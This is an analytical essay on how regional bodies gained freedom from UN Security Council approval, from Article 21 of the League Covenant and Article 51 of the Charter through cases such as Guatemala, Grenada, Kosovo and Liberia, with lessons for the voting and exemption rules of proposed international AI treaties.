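Some regions have wanted not only lower tariffs or their own inspectors but also the freedom to deal with threats to their security without asking a world body first. This demand arose during the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant in 1919 and the UN Charter in 1945. Both times the main pressure came from the Americas. The 1945 dispute was about the veto, and it produced Article 51 of the Charter, on self-defence.

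### One sentence for the Monroe Doctrine

In 1823 President James Monroe warned European powers not to found new colonies or interfere in the Americas. His successors used this Monroe Doctrine to justify American interventions in Latin America. President Woodrow Wilson thought of the League as an extension of the doctrine to the whole world, so at first he saw no need to mention the doctrine in the Covenant. But in March 1919, 37 Republican senators and senators-elect, more than the 33 needed to block a treaty, declared that they could not accept the draft.

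Wilson hoped that a reference to the Monroe Doctrine would win over enough US senators to approve the Covenant. Article 21 therefore protected the validity of "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine" that helped to maintain peace.

French delegates wanted to know what the Monroe Doctrine meant, and worried that it might give the United States an excuse to stay out of a European war. China's delegate, Wellington Koo, objected to the wider phrase "regional understandings", because Japan might claim one in East Asia. *Monroe Doctrine and the League of Nations*, an early legal commentary, objects that Article 21 neither defined nor recognised the doctrine. The United States had also announced the doctrine alone, so it was odd to call it an understanding.

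The League never settled what the Monroe Doctrine meant in Article 21. When Costa Rica asked in 1928, the president of the League's Council replied that only the states that had accepted such an engagement among themselves could define it. This did not help Latin American governments, because Washington claimed the sole right to interpret the doctrine. When Mexico joined the League in 1931, it stated that it had never accepted the understanding mentioned in Article 21.

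The sentence did not satisfy the Senate either. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's fifth reservation, reproduced in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021), would have kept the League from examining any question that the United States judged to be related to the doctrine, and would have let the United States alone interpret the doctrine. Wilson opposed Lodge's reservations, and the Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. The second vote was 49 to 35 in favour, seven short of the two-thirds needed. The main quarrel was over Article 10, which committed members to protect each other's territory, so better wording in Article 21 probably wouldn't have changed the result.

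Article 21 stayed in the Covenant although the United States, the country it was meant for, never joined the League. Mitchell (2021) points out in *Monroe's Shadow* that the concession raised the possibility of a world divided into "great spaces", each with its own internal order. In the 1930s Japanese officials claimed a Monroe Doctrine for Asia while Japan's army was occupying parts of China. A narrower Article 21 would hardly have stopped the army, but Japan would have had one less argument.

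### Churchill's regional councils

In May 1943, Winston Churchill proposed a world council of the leading powers, with regional councils for Europe, the Americas and the Pacific beneath it. He argued that only countries with a direct interest in a dispute would work hard enough to settle it.

Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state until late 1944, feared that the regional councils would turn into rival blocs, each under a dominant power. He also thought they would encourage Americans who wanted to look after their own hemisphere and ignore the rest of the world. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had a similar worry. A State Department paper on British plans for a Western European bloc quotes their May 1944 advice to discourage "rival spheres of influence, both Russian and British".

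Churchill's regional councils would have been subordinate to the world council, so his plan did not simply divide the world into spheres of influence. But a regional council led by a great power might not have obeyed the world council for long. President Franklin Roosevelt sympathized somewhat with regional schemes but came to share Hull's view, and American planners designed a single Security Council.

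### The approval rule and the veto

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the main proposals for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. They accepted regional bodies and encouraged them to settle local disputes peacefully, but required them to get the Security Council's authorisation before taking enforcement action. The officials could not agree on how the Council would vote.

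Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. A decision would need the votes of seven of the Council's 11 members, including all five permanent members unless the matter was procedural. A permanent member had to abstain if it was a party to a dispute that the Council was trying to settle peacefully, but it could vote on enforcement action, including action against itself.

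Together, the two rules gave each permanent member a veto over regional enforcement everywhere. If the American republics wanted to impose sanctions on an aggressor, their proposal could win ten of the 11 votes and still fail because the Soviet Union opposed it.

A few weeks after Yalta, the American republics met in Mexico City and adopted the Act of Chapultepec. It treated an attack on any American state as an attack on all of them and provided for a joint response that could include force. It applied during the war and recommended a permanent treaty afterwards. The U.S. State Department told its London embassy on 8 March that the Act did not conflict with the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, according to the department's *List of papers*, a calendar of its records on the UN's founding, but within two months the U.S. delegation was arguing about the conflict between them.

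### The dispute at San Francisco

The conference to write the Charter opened on 25 April 1945. The first exemption from the approval rule was for Europe. The Soviet Union, Britain and France had made alliances against renewed German aggression, and they wanted to be able to use them without the Council's permission. In early May the four sponsoring powers agreed to exempt action against former enemies.

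Latin American governments then asked for similar treatment. On 8 May the heads of eight delegations urged the US secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, not to let a single power outside the Americas veto action under the Act of Chapultepec. That evening Nelson Rockefeller, the official responsible for Latin America, said Soviet behaviour at the conference had made the republics lose faith in the new organisation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the United States Delegation*.

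The Latin American governments had bargaining power. A press report of 10 May, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, put their bloc at 20 votes. Important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so 17 of the roughly 50 governments at the conference could block one. The American delegation also had to consider the Senate, and wanted to avoid a repeat of 1920, when the Senate rejected the League Covenant. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator and a member of the delegation, supported the Latin Americans' demand.

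The simplest solution was to exempt the Americas by name. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, favoured this and hoped that nobody else would ask for an exemption. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the United States Delegation* record that Alberto Lleras Camargo, the Colombian foreign minister, would also accept a similar exemption for the Arab states and saw no danger in having three or four such regions.

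The delegation also considered authorising the inter-American system in advance. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's main planner for the UN, thought this would amount to an exemption, because the United States could always veto an attempt by the Council to take over. He also objected to regional enforcement because the American republics had built their system on consultation and non-intervention, and using force under it would mean large-scale intervention.

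Australia and Belgium wanted to change the voting rule instead. Australia's plan, recorded in the United Nations Information Organizations' *Documents of the United Nations Conference on International Organization* (1945), would have required seven votes for regional action, including those of three of the five permanent members. One or two permanent members could not have blocked it by themselves. If the Council neither acted nor authorised the region to act, the region could have acted anyway. Belgium agreed that the great powers' special responsibilities justified a general veto, but not a veto over regional action.

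This was the most direct answer to the Latin American complaint, but it would have reduced the great powers' control over the use of force. They eventually accepted a solution that left the veto unchanged.

### From a regional exemption to self-defence

On 10 May Harold Stassen, a US delegate, proposed that the Charter state that it did not take away the "inherent right of self-defense". His draft mentioned the Act of Chapultepec and the Monroe Doctrine. The republics could then respond to an attack without the Council's permission, while other uses of force would still need it.

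John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the delegation, doubted that there was much of a problem, because the Act only recommended a future treaty. He put the odds against a conflict with the UN at 99 to 1. He was wrong about the treaty, which the American republics signed in 1947.

The U.S. delegates spent the morning of 12 May on the wording. The State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* show that they understood other countries might seek similar arrangements. Dulles suggested protecting only "existing" arrangements and giving the Council a veto over new ones. Stassen replied that the United States could not deny others an advantage it had secured for itself. Virginia Gildersleeve, the dean of Barnard College, also thought the United States could not get such an arrangement without offering the same possibility to the rest of the world.

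The idea that a country could act in self-defence beyond its own territory startled British officials. Their foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared it would give regional groups wide freedom to act. He preferred a French text that would suit the British Commonwealth because it applied to any group of states. But the French text was even looser, since it let members do whatever they considered necessary for "peace, right and justice" if the Council failed to reach a decision. Hull warned from Washington that the American draft would also weaken the world organisation.

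The American draft allowed self-defence if the Council did "not succeed in preventing aggression". Green Hackworth, the State Department's legal adviser, asked when the Council would count as having failed, and Pasvolsky asked who would decide whether aggression had occurred. Senator Tom Connally worried that a group impatient with the Council could act as a bloc. Pasvolsky answered that the problem was worse, because members of the group could themselves veto the Council's action. He considered this danger unavoidable. The delegation approved the draft unanimously, and Stettinius read it to President Harry Truman over the telephone.

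The five powers negotiated the text for another eight days. They removed the name of the Act of Chapultepec, which Dulles had wanted to include partly to discourage less well-founded groups from claiming the same right. They also replaced the test of whether the Council had failed, allowing states to defend themselves as soon as an armed attack occurred and to continue "until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary" to restore peace. According to a report of 22 May in Papers Past, the Soviet counter-draft had accepted the principle of immediate self-defence.

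On 23 May the conference's committee on regional arrangements adopted the text unanimously. Lleras Camargo, who chaired it, said that the term "collective self-defense" came from the need to preserve regional systems like the inter-American one. Fifteen other Latin American delegations supported his statement, and Argentina did so separately. Egypt claimed the same right for the Arab League, and France extended the principle to mutual assistance in general, so an exemption that had started with the Western Hemisphere now applied to any group of states.

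Some governments remained uneasy. New Zealand feared conflict between regional groups and proposed that the UN should approve every regional arrangement, but the committee rejected the proposal. The chairman of Cuba's delegation considered the inter-American system unsettled until its rules were agreed at the conference that Stettinius had promised in Truman's name.

The committee also voted 29 to 8 to recommend placing the new clause in a separate section of the chapter on peace and security. The Soviet delegate objected that the clause belonged with the Council's enforcement powers, since a state would exercise the right only until the Council acted. The final Charter put the clause with those powers in Chapter VII and the rules on regional bodies in Chapter VIII.

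### What Articles 51 to 54 allow

The table shows how the finished Charter treats some typical actions by a regional organisation or its members.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mediate in a border dispute between two members | Allowed without approval. Members should try this before taking a local dispute to the Council (Article 52) |
| Help a member that is under armed attack | Allowed at once, but the states involved must report it immediately, and the Council keeps its power to act (Article 51) |
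| Use force against a state that has attacked nobody | Needs the Council's authorisation (Article 53) |
| Carry out a treaty against renewed aggression by a wartime enemy | Exempt from authorisation until the UN takes over responsibility (Article 53) |
| Plan or carry out any activity to maintain peace | Members must keep the Council fully informed (Article 54) |

The Security Council may investigate any dispute that could threaten peace, even while a regional body is mediating it, and any UN member may bring such a dispute to the Council. Peru warned the committee that a regional body and the Council might deal with the same case at once. Lleras Camargo replied that the Council should only investigate and encourage a settlement until the regional effort had failed. But the Charter does not define when a regional effort has failed, so a government could still argue for whichever body was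 likely to favour it.

The Charter does not define "enforcement action" either. The term clearly covers an invasion that is not self-defence, but it is less clear whether it covers a regional trade embargo, which would then need approval. Later disputes were partly about this question.

The exception for wartime enemies was supposed to be temporary. It lasts until the governments concerned ask the UN to take responsibility for preventing new aggression, so the states that benefit from it largely control when it ends. The great powers discussed a French amendment to the clause on 29 May, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Tenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments*, and had still not finished on 4 June. The General Assembly called the clause obsolete in 1995, but it is still in the Charter.

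### How the exemption answered the veto

When the Council takes no decision, Article 53 still forbids regional enforcement, but Article 51 allows collective self-defence to continue. So a veto can stop an alliance from attacking a country it considers dangerous, but can't stop it from defending a member. The alliance's friends on the Council can also veto a resolution that would end the defence, as Pasvolsky had foreseen.

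The veto was one reason for the exemption, but Lleras Camargo also thought that a regional system could keep the peace in the Americas better than a world body, and he might have asked for special terms even under majority voting. Still, the urgent demand on 8 May was specifically about a veto by a non-American power, and Australia's plan would have met it without a general right to act collectively. The great powers kept their veto over the Council's decisions but let states defend each other without the Council's approval. A year later, the American Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy proposed instead to remove the veto over punishing violations.

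## What regional bodies did under the Security Council veto

Six well-known interventions between 1954 and 1999 tested the UN Charter's rule that regional enforcement action needs the Security Council's approval. In five, a permanent member led the region and mostly used the regional body to support what it had already decided to do. In the sixth, in Liberia, West African states acted without any permanent member, and the Council praised them afterwards.

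The table lists votes as for, against and abstaining. Since 1966, a Council decision has needed nine of 15 votes, up from seven of 11.

| Case | Who acted | Council approval beforehand | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1954 | Exiles armed by the United States | None | Referral to the regional body: 10–1–0, vetoed by the Soviet Union. Further debate: 4–5–2, refused |
| Cuba, 1962 | US Navy, backed by the Organization of American States | Not sought | None on the naval action |
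| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Soviet Union and Warsaw Pact allies | Not sought | Condemnation: 10–2–3, vetoed by the Soviet Union |
| Grenada, 1983 | United States and Caribbean states | Not sought | Condemnation: 11–1–3, vetoed by the United States |
| Liberia, 1990 | Economic Community of West African States | None | None at first; praise in 1991 and 1992 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | NATO | Not sought | Condemnation: 3–12–0, rejected |

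### Five interventions led by a great power

In June 1954, exiles whom the CIA had armed and trained crossed into Guatemala from Honduras to overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz. Guatemala appealed to the Security Council. The United States wanted the Organization of American States (OAS), which the American republics had founded in 1948, to handle the complaint instead. Ten of the Council's 11 members voted to send it there, but the Soviet Union vetoed the referral. The Council then unanimously called for an end to the bloodshed.

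The attack continued, and on 25 June Guatemala asked for another debate. No state can veto an agenda item, so Washington had to keep the request from getting the seven votes it needed. It pressed Britain and France to abstain, and the request got only four. Árbenz resigned two days later, before OAS investigators had reached the country. The OAS never approved the invasion, but its claim to deal with the dispute first gave Council members a respectable reason not to take up Guatemala's complaint.

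On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the US navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The United States wanted active support from the Organization of American States, which backed this "quarantine" the next day. The vote was unanimous once Uruguay's delegate received his instructions, but Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia abstained on a passage that recommended using force against the missiles themselves.

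Washington valued this vote. A US Justice Department memorandum warned that publicising the missiles and then doing nothing would make it harder to create the urgency needed for OAS action. But Kennedy announced the quarantine before he had the region's approval. The Security Council debated rival American and Soviet draft resolutions without voting on either. On 28 October, after dealing directly with Kennedy, the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles.

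On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded Czechoslovakia, with East German support, to end its communist government's liberal reforms. The Soviet government said that Czechoslovak leaders had asked for help and that the allies were exercising collective self-defence. The Czechoslovak government denied having asked, and no outside state had attacked the country. Five hardliners had written a letter asking for help, but it became public only in 1992. Romania, also a Warsaw Pact member, refused to take part and condemned the invasion, but this did not change the outcome. Soviet troops stayed until 1991.

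The United States invaded Grenada on 25 October 1983, six days after soldiers from a rival faction had killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. A few hundred soldiers and police from Caribbean states joined several thousand American troops. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, which had seven small members, had asked for the intervention. The US government also cited a request from Grenada's governor-general and the danger to American students on the island. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion, and the General Assembly then deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9, with 27 abstentions.

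Many OAS members also criticised the 1983 invasion of Grenada. The United States had relied on the OAS in 1962, when it could win a vote there, and on the much smaller Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States in 1983, when it probably couldn't. The UN Charter does not define a region, so a great power can often find a group of neighbours that agrees with it. An AI treaty could face the same problem if any group of members could call itself a region and claim the right to enforce the rules.

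NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. The allies didn't ask the Security Council for authorisation because they expected Russia and China to veto it. In the UN statement *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement* (1999), Kofi Annan accepted that force is sometimes legitimate but said the Council should be involved in any decision to use it.

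Two days later Russia, Belarus and India asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing. Their draft called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the Charter, including Article 53 (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force*, 1999). Only Russia, China and Namibia voted in favour. Five of the 12 states that voted against were NATO members (Miller, *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, 1999). Without those five, the draft would still have lost by seven votes to three.

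The states that voted against the draft did not all give the same reasons. Britain called the bombing an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. The Netherlands argued that the bombing followed from an earlier Council resolution that Yugoslavia had violated. Slovenia would have preferred the Council's authorisation, but said that the Council's responsibility for peace was primary and not exclusive. Russia replied that members who rejected the draft were placing themselves in "a situation of lawlessness".

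### West African troops in Liberia

The Liberian civil war began in December 1989, when about 100 rebels under Charles Taylor, a former minister, invaded from Côte d'Ivoire. Nolte (1993) describes what followed in detail in *Restoring Peace by Regional Action*. By July 1990 the war had killed more than 20,000 people, by most estimates, and displaced more than half the population. President Samuel Doe controlled little more than the area around his palace, and a second rebel leader, Prince Johnson, held parts of the capital, Monrovia.

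Doe asked for help from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which had 16 members, including Liberia. American troops came only to evacuate US citizens. Security Council members also seem to have informally discouraged West African governments from bringing the war before the Council. In August a committee of ECOWAS leaders decided to send a force, and 3,000 to 4,000 troops, mostly from Nigeria and Ghana, landed on the 25th. Newspapers reported that the UN secretary-general had advised ECOWAS that it needed no authorisation from the Council.

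The force was supposed to monitor a ceasefire, but Taylor had not agreed to one. He opposed the landing, and the troops soon had orders to drive his men out of Monrovia. On 10 September, Johnson's fighters captured Doe while he was visiting the force's headquarters and killed him. A conference of Liberian groups chose an interim government, which took office in November.

The Council first spoke in January 1991, when its president "commended" ECOWAS on behalf of all members, and it commended ECOWAS again in May 1992. That October Taylor attacked Monrovia, and ECOWAS imposed an arms embargo and economic sanctions on his territory. It then asked the Council to make the sanctions binding on every country. In Resolution 788, the Council imposed a worldwide arms embargo that exempted the ECOWAS force, but it only asked other states to respect the economic sanctions.

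Nolte cautiously judged the intervention worthwhile because it had prevented even worse killing in Monrovia and nobody else was willing to send troops. But the war lasted until 1996, Taylor won the presidential election in 1997, and another civil war began in 1999. West African governments had shown that a region could act without a great power, but they could not quickly impose a settlement.

### The legal arguments

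American lawyers argued that the Cuban quarantine was not "enforcement action", because the OAS had only recommended it and no member was obliged to take part. They chose not to claim self-defence, because nobody had attacked the United States and they didn't want other governments to stretch Article 51 in the same way.

They had some support for this. In 1960 the OAS had imposed diplomatic and economic sanctions on the Dominican Republic, whose ruler had tried to have Venezuela's president killed. The Soviet Union asked the Security Council to approve the sanctions, because a vote to approve them would have implied that the OAS needed permission. The Council only took note of them. In July 1962 the International Court of Justice also distinguished enforcement from peacekeeping operations that the host state had consented to.

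The best reply is that a recommendation can lead to as much coercion as an order. Neither Cuba nor the Soviet Union had consented to the quarantine. When the US Navy boarded a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter on 26 October, the crew faced the same search whether the OAS had ordered it or only recommended it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rx Naval Quarantine* points out that the operation had most features of a traditional blockade. If a recommendation were enough to avoid Article 53, regional bodies would issue recommendations instead of orders.

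Brunson MacChesney (1963), an American lawyer, defended the quarantine more broadly as "substantial compliance" with the world community's principles and procedures. He argued that states will react anyway when their survival is threatened, so a law that forbids even moderate responses leaves them acting outside it. This is a good reason to judge the quarantine leniently, but it would also excuse any state that sincerely felt threatened, even one that misread the evidence.

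An AI treaty could avoid part of this dispute by listing the measures that need central approval. The list could include chip embargoes, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, whether a bloc ordered or only recommended them. Negotiators would still have to decide whether to include ordinary export controls.

American lawyers also argued that the Council had approved the quarantine by letting it continue. The Kosovo vote is stronger evidence for this kind of argument, since 12 members voted against Russia's draft condemning the bombing. Their votes showed substantial political support for NATO, or at least little support for the draft.

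However, a permanent member can veto a resolution condemning its own intervention. Ten members voted to condemn the invasion of Czechoslovakia and 11 voted to condemn the invasion of Grenada, so both resolutions would have passed without the vetoes. If failure to condemn counted as approval, the Council would have approved both invasions even though most of its members voted to condemn them. Even in the Kosovo vote, any one of the United States, Britain and France could have defeated the draft alone. Article 53 requires the Council to authorise enforcement, which it does not do by rejecting a condemnation.

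In *Reading Article 53 Against the Practice It No Longer Describes*, Rawat and Sinha (2026) add that a state's silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a response and the state is able to give one. Some states stay silent for reasons unrelated to the law. In the Council's 2025 debates on the Sahel, for instance, Russia objected to sanctions and exclusion as political tools but did not argue that regional bodies had acted without the necessary authorisation.

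A third defence is that the Council can approve an intervention afterwards. It praised ECOWAS in Liberia and, in 1997, supported its efforts in Sierra Leone, where ECOWAS had also intervened without prior authorisation. After the Kosovo war, the Council authorised an international force there with substantial NATO participation. Any permanent member could have blocked these decisions, so they are better evidence of approval than silence is.

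The Security Council can approve the presence of troops after a war without endorsing the war itself. By June 1999 Kosovo needed someone to keep order, and Russia could vote for an international force there while still considering NATO's bombing illegal. More generally, once troops have arrived, the Council has to choose between accepting them and risking chaos if they leave. Approval at that point does not replace the independent judgement that Article 53 of the UN Charter was supposed to make governments seek before they used force.

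The Security Council's statements on Liberia are ambiguous. Nolte considers three interpretations: that the Council authorised the operation, that it offered only political support, or that it thought authorisation unnecessary. He rejects the first because the Council normally uses explicit language when it authorises force. He rejects the second because the Council could hardly commend an intervention and later complain that it had lacked permission. This leaves the third interpretation, which he explains by suggesting that Council members probably believed the Liberian government had invited the troops.

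This makes consent very important, although the consent in Liberia was rather weak. Doe had lost most of the country when he asked for help, and he died 16 days after the troops landed. Nolte thinks the interim government could lawfully agree to the force's presence. But he warns that a government kept in power by foreign soldiers cannot consent indefinitely, because intervening states could otherwise create a puppet regime and use its invitation to justify their intervention.

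MIRI's draft AI treaty also relies on reviewing a member's attack on a suspected superintelligence project after it happens. Leaving review until afterwards could be necessary if a dangerous training run were days from completion. But the treaty's governing council could not restore a destroyed data centre, and an attacker could usually claim to have prevented a catastrophe that nobody else could observe.

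### The African Union's right to intervene

In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council cut its peacekeeping force there to a few hundred people. African governments founded the African Union a few years later, and Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act of 2000 gave it the right to intervene in member states in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The heads of state decide whether to intervene, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus.

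Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act does not say whether an intervention also needs the Security Council's approval. The Union's 2005 common position on UN reform, the Ezulwini Consensus, stated that the Council could approve a regional intervention "after the fact" in urgent cases. As Rawat and Sinha point out, many African governments see this as adapting to a slow or divided Council rather than rejecting the UN.

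Under Article 103 of the Charter, states' obligations to the UN override their obligations under other treaties, so the Union's right to intervene cannot remove the need for Council approval where Article 53 applies. Supporters can argue that members consented in advance by joining the Union, and that an intervention would therefore not be enforcement against an unwilling state. But the government in power when the troops arrived might strongly object.

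African leaders have been more cautious about using the African Union's right to intervene under Article 4(h) than its wording suggests. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of up to 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence was increasing, and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused it. Burundi refused, and in January 2016 the heads of state decided not to send the force without its consent. They probably worried about a long war and about setting a precedent that could be used against their own governments.

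Regional forces usually act at the request of a government. When soldiers tried to overthrow the government of Benin in December 2025, ECOWAS authorised troops from four members to defend the government, apparently at its request. Rawat and Sinha argue that intervention by consent has expanded to cover nearly all military action by African regional bodies. The Security Council has no formal veto over such operations if the consent is genuine.

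### Paying for African missions

African missions have often depended on outside money, which gives the Security Council influence over them even where Article 53 does not. In December 2023 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2719, which allows UN members' compulsory contributions to fund missions led by the African Union. *What now for Security Council resolution 2719?* (casquebleu) reports that the United States dropped its opposition only after the drafters limited this funding to 75 per cent of a mission's annual budget.

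A mission costing $100 million a year could therefore get up to $75 million from UN contributions and would need to find the rest elsewhere. The UN and the African Union must plan each mission together, and the Council must authorise each one individually, so any of the five permanent members can veto the funding.

The first attempt to use Resolution 2719 failed. The Council had endorsed a new African Union mission in Somalia, AUSSOM, to help the government fight the Islamist group al-Shabaab from January 2025. African governments wanted the mission to use the new funding, but in May 2025 the Council could not agree, mainly because the United States objected. Security Council Report (2025) says African Union representatives later complained that the obstacle was a lack of political will, not of technical capacity. Rawat and Sinha report that no mission had used the framework as of August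 2026.

AUSSOM continued under its existing arrangements, and in December 2025 the Council extended its authorisation for a year, with 11,826 uniformed personnel. A separate UN office supplies it with food, fuel and transport. That office had an approved budget of $520.6 million for 2025–26 but had to spend 25 per cent less than planned. A trust fund for the Somali forces who fight alongside AUSSOM also ran short of money, and deliveries of fuel and rations to those forces stopped between May and July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Private Meeting On the African Union Support and Stabilization Mission in Somalia* (2026).

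American policy changed several times in 2026. In September Washington told the African Union that it would stop supporting the supply office after December, apart from a one-year wind-down. In October the US representative Jeffrey Bartos told the Security Council that missions funded under Resolution 2719 could be useful if they were small and short, with clear objectives, and that the United States would decide case by case. Africa Confidential's *Washington relents but keeps its veto on peacekeeping* (2026) reports that the US priorities were Sudan, eastern Congo and the Sahel, not Somalia.

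In November, the State Department said it would support extending both AUSSOM and the supply office for a year, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Backs One-Year Renewal of UN, AU Security Missions in Somalia* (2026). Ten days later, the African Union approved the first two stages of a smaller mission, lasting until the end of 2027. It warned that a withdrawal driven by lack of money could help al-Shabaab retake towns and supply routes, according to The Rio Times' *African Union Backs Phased Somalia Pullout* (2026). AUSSOM's current authorisation expires on 31 December 2026.

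Rawat and Sinha think the Council is replacing its power to approve regional force with the power to decide whether to fund it. This is partly right, though Somalia is an awkward example because the Council has authorised the mission there every year. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger fit the argument better. They left ECOWAS in January 2025, formed their own alliance and reportedly carried out joint air strikes inside Mali in mid-2026 without involving the Council. They needed no UN money, so the Council could not restrain them by withholding it.

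### Who the approval rule restrained

When a great power led the region, the approval rule did little to restrain it, because the leader could veto any order to stop. Such vetoes were decisive in 1968 and 1983. Regional partners' influence varied. NATO decides by consensus, so any of its 19 members could have blocked the bombing of Yugoslavia, but Romania could not stop the Soviet Union. By abstaining, Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia signalled that support for the quarantine did not extend to an attack on Cuba, although Kennedy could still have ordered one.

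African organisations had no permanent member of the Security Council to protect them. The Council could have imposed sanctions on the ECOWAS states in 1990, and none of them could have vetoed the decision. The African Union's missions have depended on money that others control. The organisations' own members also limited what they could do, as Burundi's case shows. In 2023 ECOWAS threatened to use force after a coup in Niger, but its members disagreed and it never intervened.

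A region without a great power can still have a dominant member. Nigeria supplied many of the troops in Liberia, and Taylor questioned their impartiality from the beginning. The Arab League sent a mainly Syrian force to Lebanon in 1976. The League's mandate ended in the early 1980s, but Syrian troops stayed as occupiers until 2005.

Six cases are too few to show how often regional autonomy helps or harms. They are also all interventions, so they leave out plans that governments abandoned because they couldn't get the Council's approval, and they probably make the rule look weaker than it was. Great powers have sometimes followed the rule. In 2011 the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone over Libya, and the United States, Britain and France obtained the Council's authorisation before bombing, though Russia and China later complained that NATO had exceeded it.

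If an AI treaty let every regional body impose sanctions or attack data centres without central approval, an alliance led by the United States could do so immediately with its own money and forces. The African Union would have the same legal right, but it might have to ask the United States to help pay for using it.

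## How a veto changes what an exemption does

Under the UN Charter, deadlock in the Security Council blocks regional enforcement but lets collective self-defence continue. Drafters of an AI treaty would likewise have to decide, for each exemption, whether deadlock blocks the exempted action or lets it continue.

### What happens if nobody decides

A default rule determines what happens to an exemption if the central body makes no decision. If the exemption stands until members revoke it, any veto holder can keep it in place, even when everyone else thinks it has become dangerous. If it lapses unless members renew it, any veto holder can end an exemption that all the others consider safe and useful.

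Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal already has enough ordinary votes and each veto holder independently has a 30 per cent chance of blocking it. The proposal passes 49 per cent of the time (0.7²) with two veto holders and about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵) with five.

| Veto holders | Chance that a proposal passes | Exemption survives a vote to revoke it | Exemption survives a vote to renew it |
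|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| Five | 17% | 83% | 17% |

In this example, the default rule makes almost no difference with two veto holders, but with five it determines whether the exemption is fairly secure or very fragile. The effect grows with repeated votes, so an exemption that needed renewal every year would survive three votes only about 12 per cent of the time with two veto holders and less than 1 per cent of the time with five.

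Real vetoes are not independent. A veto holder that belongs to the exempt bloc, or leads it, will almost certainly block revocation of the exemption, whatever the others think. The United States used its veto this way after invading Grenada, as did the Soviet Union after invading Czechoslovakia. A determined rival with a veto can likewise block the exemption's renewal.

Veto holders also vote in groups. If Britain, France and the United States always voted as one bloc and China and Russia as another, the five vetoes would work like two, and a proposal would pass 49 per cent of the time. Governments also trade votes, and they often don't propose measures they expect another state to veto. Negotiators would therefore learn more from asking which veto holders gain from an exemption than from counting vetoes.

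### One European request under three drafts

Suppose the EU wants to train a medical research model in Finland with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would take 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 231 days. Three published drafts would require permission for this run, but they give the decision to very different people. None has a procedure for regional exemptions, so the EU could seek either a permit for this run or an amendment covering all European training.

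The earliest draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, dates from September 2025 and accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives an International Superintelligence Agency an executive council of 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are countries elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority.

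A permit for the European run would need a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if every member takes part. The ten elected members could therefore outvote all five permanent members. The agency's director-general would also have to consider the work safe. The draft doesn't say how the council would withdraw a permit, but under its general voting rule eight votes would probably be enough, fewer than the ten needed to grant one.

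An amendment is much harder, because any party can block it by objecting, whereas nobody has a veto on the agency's council. If 190 states had joined and each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, an amendment would pass about 15 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁹⁰). Removing a European exemption later would take another amendment, which any of the EU's 27 members could block.

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 reuses much of this text but begins with a council of only the United States and China. New council decisions need both countries' agreement. The technical body could allow the European run as an exception, but either country could veto it. Inspectors from both countries would probably also have to approve the run in writing at the site. If neither country acted, the exception would stand, but the training probably could not go ahead.

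The September draft let a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline. Under the November draft, a run of that size can't start until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it.

Once Europe had its exception, the veto could protect it. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and read literally this includes a decision to withdraw an exception or pause a run. If the United States wanted the European model to exist, it could use its veto to stop China from ending the exception through the treaty's ordinary procedures.

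The EU itself would have no vote at any stage. States outside the council may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. Those states also couldn't pressure the council by withholding money, because only its members pay the regular budget. Europe's best hope of influence would be a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include states with leverage over AI development. The Netherlands has some leverage because it is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But either existing member could refuse to admit a new one, and a new member would bring another veto.

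MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, which Forethought published, ties votes to shares in the project. The United States holds 52 per cent and the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing share 10 per cent, and later investors can buy the remaining 23. Major decisions, which include amendments and enforcement, need two-thirds of the votes. Permission for large training runs is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve or refuse the European run by itself. It could apparently also raise or lower the 10²⁷ threshold alone, since that is not on the list either.

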